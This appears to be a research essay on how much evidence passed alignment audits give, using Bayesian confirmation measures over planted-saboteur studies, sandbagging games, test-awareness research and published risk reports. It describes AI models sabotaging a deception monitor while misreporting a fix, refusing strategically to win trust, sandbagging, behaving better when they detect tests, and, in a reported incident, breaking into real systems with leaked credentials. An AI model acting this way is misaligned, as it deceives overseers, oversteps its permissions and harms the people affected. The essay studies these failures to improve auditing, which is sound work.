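The 25% row has the same values as the single test in the three-hypothesis example. That test caught every openly misaligned system at once, while a series of weaker tests catches them gradually.

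A series of passes counts as "strong" evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale only if its likelihood ratio is at least 20, so e can be no more than 5%. "Very strong" evidence requires e to be below 0.7%. If just 1% of the misalignment probability belongs to assistants that never sabotage anything during a test, this ceiling lowers the likelihood ratio for the coding assistant that passed 1,000 tests from about 23,000 to below 100. Someone who began with a 50% probability of misalignment would then end at about 1%, instead of less than 1 in 20,000.

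Someone who is unsure about e must average its possible values before calculating the ceiling. If e is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, its average is 25%, so the ceiling is 4. Averaging the ceilings for the two values, 100 and about 2, would wrongly give 51. The correct ceiling therefore depends far more on the chance that systems which pass everything are common than on the chance that they are rare.

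If aligned systems sometimes fail by mistake, a longer clean record can be weaker evidence of alignment than a shorter one. Suppose each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing an aligned system, but never fails a misaligned system that behaves well only when tested. The likelihood ratio of a clean record then peaks at about 2.8 after five tests. After 28 tests, an aligned system has only a 24% chance of a clean record, while a misaligned one has a 25% chance, so a clean record is slight evidence *against* alignment. This result depends on the false alarms being limited to aligned systems, because they would cancel out of the ratio if they were equally common among all systems.

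Raising the ceiling requires evidence that would differ between an aligned system and a deceptive one that has so far passed every test. Jermyn suggests several experiments that might provide it. One is to impair a large model, for example by adding random disturbances, and see whether it improves at any capability that deception requires. An impairment shouldn't improve a capability, so an improvement would suggest that the model had been hiding it. Another is to test models on very different data, in case some models mistake the test for real use. A third is to study models of intermediate size, which may be barely able to deceive and therefore easier to catch.

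A successful experiment of this kind lowers e, because some systems that passed every earlier test would fail it. Jermyn warns that a capable enough model could anticipate these experiments too. If it predicted that a falling score would arouse suspicion, it could let its score level off instead. Jermyn therefore proposes that companies agree not to deploy any model above a set level of deceptive capability, beyond which no behavioral result would be trustworthy.

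## How often would a misaligned system pass?

The most direct way to estimate b, the pass rate of misaligned systems, is to test systems known to be misaligned. Few such systems arise without deliberate training, so researchers train models to misbehave, mix them with ordinary models and ask auditors to tell the two apart. The share of misaligned models that the auditors miss is an estimate of b, and the share of ordinary models that they clear is an estimate of a.

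### A blind audit of five models

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of this audit would catch a model trying to sabotage the company.

The researchers started with a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses, and trained three saboteur models on those responses with the instructions removed. They trained one on flagrant sabotage, such as deleting files, and the other two on mostly subtle sabotage. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic after seeing the company violate safety rules. The two benign models were the original variant and a copy with extra training on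 documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

An automated agent ran the models through simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. He said he would try hard to block broad deployment of the saboteurs.

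In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by making the program's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In another, an employee pressed a saboteur to release a model without authorization. The saboteur refused, as an aligned model would, but in its written reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might build trust if the situation was a test. An auditor who saw only its actions would have counted the refusal as good behavior.

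On its own, the agent found only the flagrant saboteur. It had flagged the other two in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. The benign models also behaved badly fairly often, so the two saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded without him if the benign models had behaved as well as the Claude models on the market.

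The benign models passed only in a weak sense. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, and in a real audit such warning signs would have led to further investigation. If a pass requires that the evaluators find no misalignment, it is doubtful that either model passed.

### What three catches in three establish

The auditor caught all three saboteurs, but b could still be well above zero. If b were 0.63, the audit would catch any one saboteur 37% of the time and all three 5% of the time (0.37³). A higher b would make three catches even less likely, so 0.63 is the 95% upper bound. If b is 0.63 and aligned systems always pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favor of alignment.

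The evidence about a is even weaker. Both benign models passed, which would happen 5% of the time even if a were only 0.22. If a were that low and b were 0.63, a pass would count against alignment, but the chance of getting all five answers right would be only 1 in 400. So it is reasonable to think that a pass on this audit favors alignment, though five models are too few to estimate how strongly.

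The table below uses three values of b. If b is 0.017, the test would catch all three of three misaligned systems 95% of the time. If b is 0.21, it would do so half the time, and if b is 0.63, it would do so 5% of the time. The table assumes that aligned systems always pass, and it uses natural logarithms for l.

| Prior | b | Posterior | d | r | Likelihood ratio | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
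| 50% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 0.48 | 1.97 | 59 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 82.9% | 0.33 | 1.66 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 61.3% | 0.11 | 1.23 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.017 | 99.8% | 0.10 | 1.11 | 59 | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 97.8% | 0.08 | 1.09 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 93.4% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

For anyone deciding whether to release a system, the uncertainty about b matters far more than the choice of measure. A 50% prior probability of misalignment falls to a posterior of 1.7% at the lowest b, but only to 39% at the highest. These posteriors don't depend on the choice between d, Z or any other measure.

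The choice of measure can affect whether people call the evidence strong. The cut-offs used earlier were a d of 0.2, an r of 2, a Z of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 20. At the lowest b, a pass meets the cut-offs for d, Z and the likelihood ratio if the prior is 50%, but only those for Z and the likelihood ratio if the prior is 90%. At the highest b, it meets none at either prior. So the choice of measure affects whether the evidence counts as strong only if the audit is fairly good, and three saboteurs are too few to establish that it is.

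A reader with a high prior who uses r could easily overlook the problem. At a prior of 90%, r falls only from 1.11 to 1.04 as b rises from its lowest value to its highest, but the probability of misalignment after a pass becomes 35 times as high.

Someone who needs a single value should average over the possible values of b. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the audit, the average after three catches in three is 0.2, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. The average is a reasonable summary of a small experiment, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

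Auditing more saboteurs would narrow the range. Auditors would have to catch 59 in a row to be 95% confident that b is at most 0.05, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 20 if aligned systems always pass. For the same confidence in a ratio of at least 150, which Kass and Raftery call "very strong", auditors would have to catch 448 in a row. Each saboteur would have to be made separately, because auditing one saboteur 59 times shows only how reliably the audit catches that one.

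### Audits that missed more

An earlier game shows this limitation. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three of them found the objective. This was an important early demonstration that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but all four teams examined the same model, so the result is better evidence about differences between auditors than between kinds of misalignment.

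Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide much more variety in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models by training 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, into a model in four ways. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right. They did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

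With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue. If every unsuccessful investigation counts as a pass and aligned systems always pass, b is 0.42 with the best tool and the likelihood ratio is 2.4. With ordinary chat, b is about 0.65 and the ratio is 1.6.

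The success rate isn't quite a detection rate. An investigator could notice that something was wrong without identifying the behavior, which would make b lower. On the other hand, the investigator had ten guesses, and b would probably be higher with fewer. The experiment provides no estimate of a, because all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the investigator always had to guess. It would have made ten guesses about an aligned model too.

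The results also varied greatly with the hidden behavior. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it did worse on animal welfare, with 37 successes, and better on deference, with 41. A single value of b therefore can't describe both behaviors.

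The most discouraging results come from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a second team tried to tell them apart. The first team could give the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

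After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model that passed was a sandbagger. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They then found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The table gives ranges for the true rate, calculated from the counts. If the true rate were at a nonzero end of its range, a result at least as extreme as the actual one would have a 5% chance.

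| Audit | Misaligned models that passed | Range for b |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, human and agent | 0 of 3 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Anthropic, agent alone | 2 of 3 | 0.14 to 0.98 |
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 0.03 to 0.97 |

Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of auditors, and the last row shows why. Their game also concerned hidden abilities, not harmful aims. Its clearest lesson is about a. When benign models had decoy habits designed to mislead the auditor, false alarms became as serious a problem as missed sandbaggers. The benign models in Anthropic's audit had no such habits.

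### Is planted misalignment easier to find?

Researchers trained all these models to misbehave. If misalignment ever arises by accident during ordinary training, auditors may find it easier or harder to detect.

Planted misalignment is probably easier to find than natural misalignment, for several reasons. The most important is that nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide it. The training can also leave traces that a natural case would lack. One saboteur, given the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to sabotage the company by inserting vulnerabilities. The auditor did not find this example during the game, but the automated agent drew out other incriminating statements by writing the start of a saboteur's answer for it and by reading its private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues note that these methods may work only on models trained in this way, although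 Bowman also caught all three saboteurs in acts of sabotage. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

But planted misalignment can also be harder to find than accidental misalignment, because the people who plant it may be trying to defeat the auditors. A model that learns directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about when to do it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think a real sandbagger that plans its behavior might therefore be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to the auditors' methods.

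Some evidence suggests that written reasoning matters a great deal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical tasks. When auditors could only converse with the models, they did much better on those whose reasoning openly used the bias. The rank correlation between the auditors' success and how openly the models' reasoning used the bias was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically.

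*AuditBench* shows most clearly how much it matters how the hidden behavior is planted. The best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Each training method produced 14 models, so the tool's overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned the same behaviors from demonstrations. If aligned systems always pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 6.5 for models trained on documents and 1.5 for those trained on demonstrations. A researcher could therefore report a low or a high b just by choosing how to make the misaligned models.

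### Models that recognize tests

Planted models also tend to give too low an estimate of b if they haven't learned to try to behave better during tests, and none of Anthropic's saboteurs had. A system can behave better during tests only if it can recognize them.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined this ability in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged a few cases of sabotage, but the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and found only false alarms. They concluded that none of the models had sabotaged anything.

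The researchers worked hard to make the simulation realistic. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell simulated work from real work only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

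Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research, but warn that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. Both statements are right. The results are evidence because b is lower than a, but b may not be much lower because a model like that could still pass.

The institute later tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card in February 2026.

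| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests far less often than its predecessors but was better at recognizing them when asked. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that models were becoming less able to recognize tests.

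Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary user messages. In every model, the best pattern ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user message over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognized a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did contain such a sign. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognized one. The result doesn't show that the models would behave differently when tested, because the test prompts came from standard benchmarks, which differ from user messages in many ways.

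If a misaligned system recognized each test independently 45.5% of the time and misbehaved whenever it didn't, it would pass ten tests only about 4 times in 10,000. But recognition rates don't measure how a system behaves when it is in doubt, and one that waited for a sure sign of real use before misbehaving could pass all ten, as with the one-sided cue described earlier.

More recent Claude models show more signs of acting on their recognition of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, an examination of its internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The complaint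 is fair, because readers need that estimate to work out b. b might not change if the awareness only led the model to remark that a situation looked artificial, but it could be much higher than the audit suggests if the awareness prevented misbehavior.

Anthropic gave early versions of Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for alignment risks. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would have taken too long, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against alignment.

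Apollo judged that the pass rates a and b were about equal, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. It was probably a little higher, since even preliminary tests might have exposed a crude saboteur. But Apollo was right not to publish a clean result, because readers would probably have taken it as much stronger evidence than it was. The UK institute also found no misbehavior in Opus 4.6, after three working days of tests, but published its result with a warning about the same problem. The two evaluators differed mainly about whether readers would take such a warning seriously, and less about the evidence.

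### A model that passed

Known cases of natural misalignment would be better evidence about b than planted ones, and there were a few in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

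In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, to complete its exercise. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers later replayed the situation with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

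Anthropic admits that its audit before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The audit had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, it would complete three runs without such an action only 0.6% of the time. The failure was therefore easy to find with the right test, but repeating the old tests probably would not have revealed it. Anthropic cautions that the new test is designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rate may be higher than in ordinary use.

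The rules for grading a test can also change b greatly. In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning described the situation as at least partly fake. A grader who excused harm for that reason would have passed all 150 runs. One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake, flagging about 1% of the model's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

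In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is good advice, because otherwise a model could pass a test despite behaving badly, just by writing that the situation wasn't real.

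Whether Mythos 5 was a misaligned system that passed depends on what "aligned" means. Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. H is the hypothesis that a system does not act on harmful *aims of its own*, and being reckless while doing somebody else's task doesn't clearly violate that. Under this narrow definition, the case shows only that audits can miss dangerous behavior, but if alignment also rules out recklessness, H was false and the model still passed.

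The audit did provide a faint warning, but it was too weak to affect the release decision. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found the released version more useful.

Even on the broad definition, we can't count Mythos 5 as a fourth trial alongside Anthropic's three saboteurs, since it became a known case because something went wrong. To estimate b from natural cases, someone would also have to count the misaligned systems that audits stopped and those that passed without anyone noticing the misalignment. Because Mythos 5 wasn't a random draw from all misaligned systems, its pass doesn't even support the claim that b is at least 0.05. If it had been one, its pass would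 support that claim, since a lower b would make such a pass less than 5% likely.

The case does show that an audit can reliably catch one kind of misalignment and miss another. Suppose an audit misses 21% of overt saboteurs and every system whose misbehavior appears only in a situation the audit leaves out. If aligned systems always pass and the second kind makes up a tenth of the probability of misalignment, b is 0.29 and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If the second kind makes up half, b is 0.60 and the ratio is 1.7. To choose between these figures, evaluators need to know how often training produces each kind, and one incident provides very little evidence about that.

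## Which published claims about passed tests survive a change of measure?

Developers have to decide whether to release their systems, and defend the decision, long before anyone knows b precisely. Engineers in older industries face a similar problem. Before a new aircraft carries passengers, they write an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim such as "the system is safe". AI companies have begun to publish similar documents, called safety cases or risk reports.

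### Confirmation measures in safety engineering

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby 2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method that uses several of the philosophers' measures by name. The paper begins with the limits of testing. A commercial aircraft should have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours. Someone who knows only that a system ran for n hours without failing can give it only about a 50% chance of running for another n. Engineers who relied on testing alone would therefore have to test an aircraft for about 115,000 years. They avoid this by starting with good reasons to think that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of that, n hours without failure are enough to expect about 10n more.

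In Assurance 2.0, engineers first state a measured claim, such as how much of the software their tests exercised, and then infer a useful claim from it, such as that the software contains no unreachable code. For a safety test, the measured claim is "the auditors found no misalignment" and the useful claim is "the system is aligned". Bloomfield and Rushby apply confirmation measures to the useful claim, since the measured claim only describes the evidence.

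They don't rely on the posterior alone, since a high prior can be enough to make it high. They therefore offer l, which they name after Good, and the logarithm of r, which they name after Keynes. Their earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), also lists d, F, m and c.

Bloomfield and Rushby include l because they think good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation as well as fit the claim. An assessor can calculate r from a prior and a posterior without considering b, the probability of the evidence if the claim were false, but must consider b to calculate l as a/b. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures because each one makes people consider different probabilities.

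Engineers can use the same reasoning to choose what evidence to collect next. After many clean tests, another one is expected, so it hardly raises the probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different type of evidence, such as an analysis of the code, that would be surprising if the claim were false.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows how a measure can mislead an assessor. Evidence raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%. The base-10 logarithm of r is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but even proof would have scored only 0.30, because a probability of 50% can at most double. The same evidence multiplies the odds by 9 and removes 80% of the doubt, so it looks much stronger on l and Z. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly suggest checking l next.

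They also expect the choice of measure to matter little in practice, because assurance requires strong confirmation and "all measures are likely to agree in these cases". This is wrong when engineers start with a high prior, as they often do. If a team is 95% confident of a claim and then gets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, its confidence rises to 99.95%. That evidence is strong on l and Z (0.99) but close to neutral on d (0.05) and r (1.05).

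Bloomfield and Rushby mention a condition that would remove such disagreements. If the evidence supports each of two independent claims above some threshold, it must also support their conjunction above that threshold. This suits a safety case, which usually needs many claims to be true together. Suppose two claims each rise from 50% to 90%, and are independent both before and after the evidence. Their conjunction rises from 25% to 81%. Z is 0.80 for each claim but 0.75 for the conjunction, so it violates the condition for any threshold between those values. A measure proposed by Shogenji, 1 − log(posterior)/log(prior), is 0.85 for each claim and for the conjunction. Any other measure that meets the condition ranks cases the same way, provided it depends only on the prior and posterior, rises with the posterior and falls with the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby don't insist on the condition,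 because they expect the ordinary measures to agree anyway.

### Assurance 2.0 and a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers in dangerous ways. It uses one ratio measure, the logarithm of r, and one difference measure, d.

One claim in Barrett and colleagues' example is that monitoring would detect every new type of cyberattack within a day. The evidence could come from automated searches of criminal chat groups and from warnings that companies' security teams share. They explain that a second source adds most when it finds attacks that the first would miss. Barrett and colleagues leave that judgment to experts and don't calculate a score.

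They also point out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for weighty enough evidence and leave practitioners to propose one for each system. This gap is serious because in Assurance 2.0 people treat a claim as true for the rest of the argument once its evidence has enough weight. Also, a claim that was probable enough beforehand could never reach a fixed threshold on d or r.

Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, state that all the measures can be written as functions of the prior and posterior alone. This is true of d, r, l, Z and F, but not of s, n, m and c, which all fell when evaluators made the earlier test stricter, even though the prior and posterior stayed the same. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote only that measures "generally" have this form, and named c and m as exceptions. The error doesn't affect what Barrett and colleagues did, since they used only d and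 the logarithm of r.

The source of the probabilities is a harder problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The copies estimated a 19% probability that "models scheme and bypass fine-tuning", with a standard deviation of 5 points over ten runs. The small spread shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time, but copies of one model can easily share an error.

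### The claims in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports don't use confirmation measures, but they make many claims about how much the company's tests show. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against people's wishes. They called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. An internal Anthropic team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and arguments.

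Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 states the argument in a form that closely matches Bayes' theorem. The argument concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which are goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations and that could lead to catastrophic sabotage.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Role in Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model trained by current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals | A low prior for misalignment |
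| 2 | The alignment assessment "found no evidence" of such goals | A pass |
| 3 | The model is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding" such goals from the assessment | A low b |

Anthropic doesn't consider any of these claims sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of such goals is "very low". The structure of this argument is sound. Suppose that "relatively unlikely" means 10%, that b, the chance that a misaligned system passes, is 5%, and that aligned systems always pass. Of 1,000 systems, all 900 aligned ones and 5 of the 100 misaligned ones would pass, so a system that passed has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned. If b is 50%, that chance rises to 5.3%, so the conclusion depends heavily on Claim 3.

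Claim 3 isn't quite a claim about b, though. A misaligned model can pass without hiding anything if the tests never include a situation in which it would misbehave. Anthropic accepts that its case against this context-dependent misalignment is "somewhat weaker" and depends more on which scenarios it tests. H, the hypothesis that the system is aligned, excludes both context-dependent misalignment and coherent dangerous goals, so a strong case against the second is only part of a case for H.

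Some of the evidence for Claim 3 comes from the SHADE-Arena test, in which researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret task while appearing to work on another. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a genuine hidden goal and similar ability "would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught". Even if every unsuccessful attempt exposed the model, it would get away with one attempt 18% of the time and with three independent attempts in a row 0.6% of the time. The inference therefore holds only if a misaligned model makes several attempts while someone is watching, which a model that waited for real use wouldn't do.

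Claims 1 and 3 also depend on each other. Anthropic's main support for Claim 1 is that people used its earlier models widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals. But if models can hide their goals, earlier ones may have done so too, and then both the low prior and the low b are wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that models can't hide their goals, in which case 5% are misaligned and b is 2%, and a 10% chance that they can, in which case 30% are misaligned and all the misaligned ones pass. Averaging the two priors and the two values of b separately gives 7.5% and 11.8%, which imply a 0.9% chance that a system that passed is misaligned. The correct figure is 3.2%, because 40% of the misaligned systems belong to the case in which models can hide their goals, which makes the true average of b 41%.

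### What METR disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether METR agreed with the claim. The distinction is useful because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is weak. METR agreed with Claims 1 and 2 and with the conclusion that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". Its verdict on Claim 3 was "Uncertain", and it wrote that the evidence "does not convincingly add up to strongly support Claim 3".

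METR's main worry was that the model might have recognized the tests. It also knew of some less serious misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. For example, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and Opus 4.5 in 5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks count as a second passed test, of a different kind. Suppose a misaligned model had a 50% chance of passing the assessment (b = 50%) and, independently, a 50% chance of getting through those weeks. The probability of misalignment then falls from 5.3% to 2.7%. But Anthropic notes that a misaligned model could in principle avoid notice for many months after release, although it thinks this very unlikely. A few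 weeks without major incidents would be hardly any evidence against a model of that kind.

METR also objected that Anthropic had not said what frequency or kind of misbehavior would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. METR called this a minor issue, but it matters for estimating b, because nobody can say how often misaligned models would pass a test without knowing what counts as a failure.

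### How later reports describe the risk

Anthropic's later publications use similar language. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concludes that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Read literally, this is an unhedged universal claim, which no finite set of tests could establish.

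In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic first described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section, then corrected the summary to "very low". thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the company called that model's risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its general estimate from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity incidents. Readers can rank the risks from these labels but can't work out how large the differences are.

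### Five kinds of claim

These publications contain five kinds of claim about tests and alignment, and the choice of measure affects only some of them.

| Claim | Example | Does it depend on the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is probably aligned | The chance of dangerous goals is "very low" | No, because it doesn't use one |
| A pass is some evidence of alignment | A test could have revealed a problem and did not | No |
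| One test is better evidence than another about the same system | Current audits are "more effective" than earlier ones | Not on d, r, l, Z and F, but it can on s, n, m and c |
| A pass supports one system's alignment more than another's | The same finding is "strong" assurance against one danger and "moderate" against another | Yes |
| A pass is strong evidence of alignment | The evidence does or doesn't "strongly" support a claim | Yes, and it also needs a scale |

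**The system is probably aligned.** People who accept the same prior and pass rates will calculate the same posterior, whichever measure they prefer. But a high posterior doesn't show that the tests provided much evidence for alignment. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 Opus was dangerously misaligned, but "very little of that doubt" came from evidence in the system card. Someone who was 97% sure that a model was aligned, and expected aligned models always to pass and misaligned ones to pass 90% of the time, would be only 97.3% sure after a pass.

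The claim that Opus 5 is riskier than earlier models doesn't depend on the choice of measure either, because it compares levels of risk, not amounts of support. The risk of a catastrophe depends on safeguards and the model's capabilities as well as the probability that the model is misaligned, so the risk could be very low even if the model is misaligned.

**A pass is some evidence of alignment.** This holds on all nine measures if a is greater than b and the prior is neither 0 nor 1. Anthropic makes a modest claim of this sort about SHADE-Arena, saying the test doesn't provide strong evidence but "could realistically have revealed concerning capabilities related to deception" and did not. Suppose models without those capabilities get a reassuring score 95% of the time, and models with them 70% of the time. A reassuring score then raises the probability that a model lacks those capabilities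 from 80% to 84%, and every measure is above its neutral value.

It isn't enough that the test could have gone badly. The bad result also has to be more likely when the problem exists.

UK AISI, the British government institute, reports that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and calls this its most encouraging finding. It also warns that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted. The result is encouraging on any measure of confirmation, provided that the tests would fail saboteurs more often than aligned models.

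**One test is better evidence than another about the same system.** Anthropic expects its current alignment assessments to be "strictly and substantially more effective" than those in its earlier auditing experiments. Suppose aligned systems pass each of the old and new assessments 95% of the time, but misaligned ones pass the old one 30% of the time and the new one 10% of the time. If the prior probability of alignment is 80%, passing the old assessment raises it to 93%, and passing the new one raises it to 97%. Passing the new assessment is better evidence of alignment on all nine measures.

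Whether the word "substantially" holds depends more on the choice of measure. In this example, the new version triples the likelihood ratio, from 3.2 to 9.5, but raises d by only 37%, from 0.127 to 0.174.

The order can also change if the new version fails many more aligned systems. A pass could then be better evidence than before on d, r, l, Z and F but worse on s, n, m and c, as with the harsher test suite earlier. Anyone who says a new audit is better should therefore say whether they mean that a pass is more convincing or that the audit sorts systems more accurately.

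**A pass supports one system's alignment more than another's.** Two systems usually have different prior probabilities of being aligned, so the measures can rank the two passes differently even if everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose a company tests two models, an update of a familiar model and one trained in a new way. Aligned models always pass both tests. Misaligned models pass the familiar model's test 10% of the time and the new model's test one time in six (about 17%).

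| | Familiar model | New model | More support for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 50% | |
| Posterior | 98.9% | 85.7% | |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 6 | Familiar model |
| F | 0.82 | 0.71 | Familiar model |
| Z | 0.89 | 0.71 | Familiar model |
| s | 0.99 | 0.86 | Familiar model |
| n | 0.90 | 0.83 | Familiar model |
| d | 0.09 | 0.36 | New model |
| r | 1.10 | 1.71 | New model |
| m | 0.09 | 0.42 | New model |
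| c | 0.08 | 0.21 | New model |

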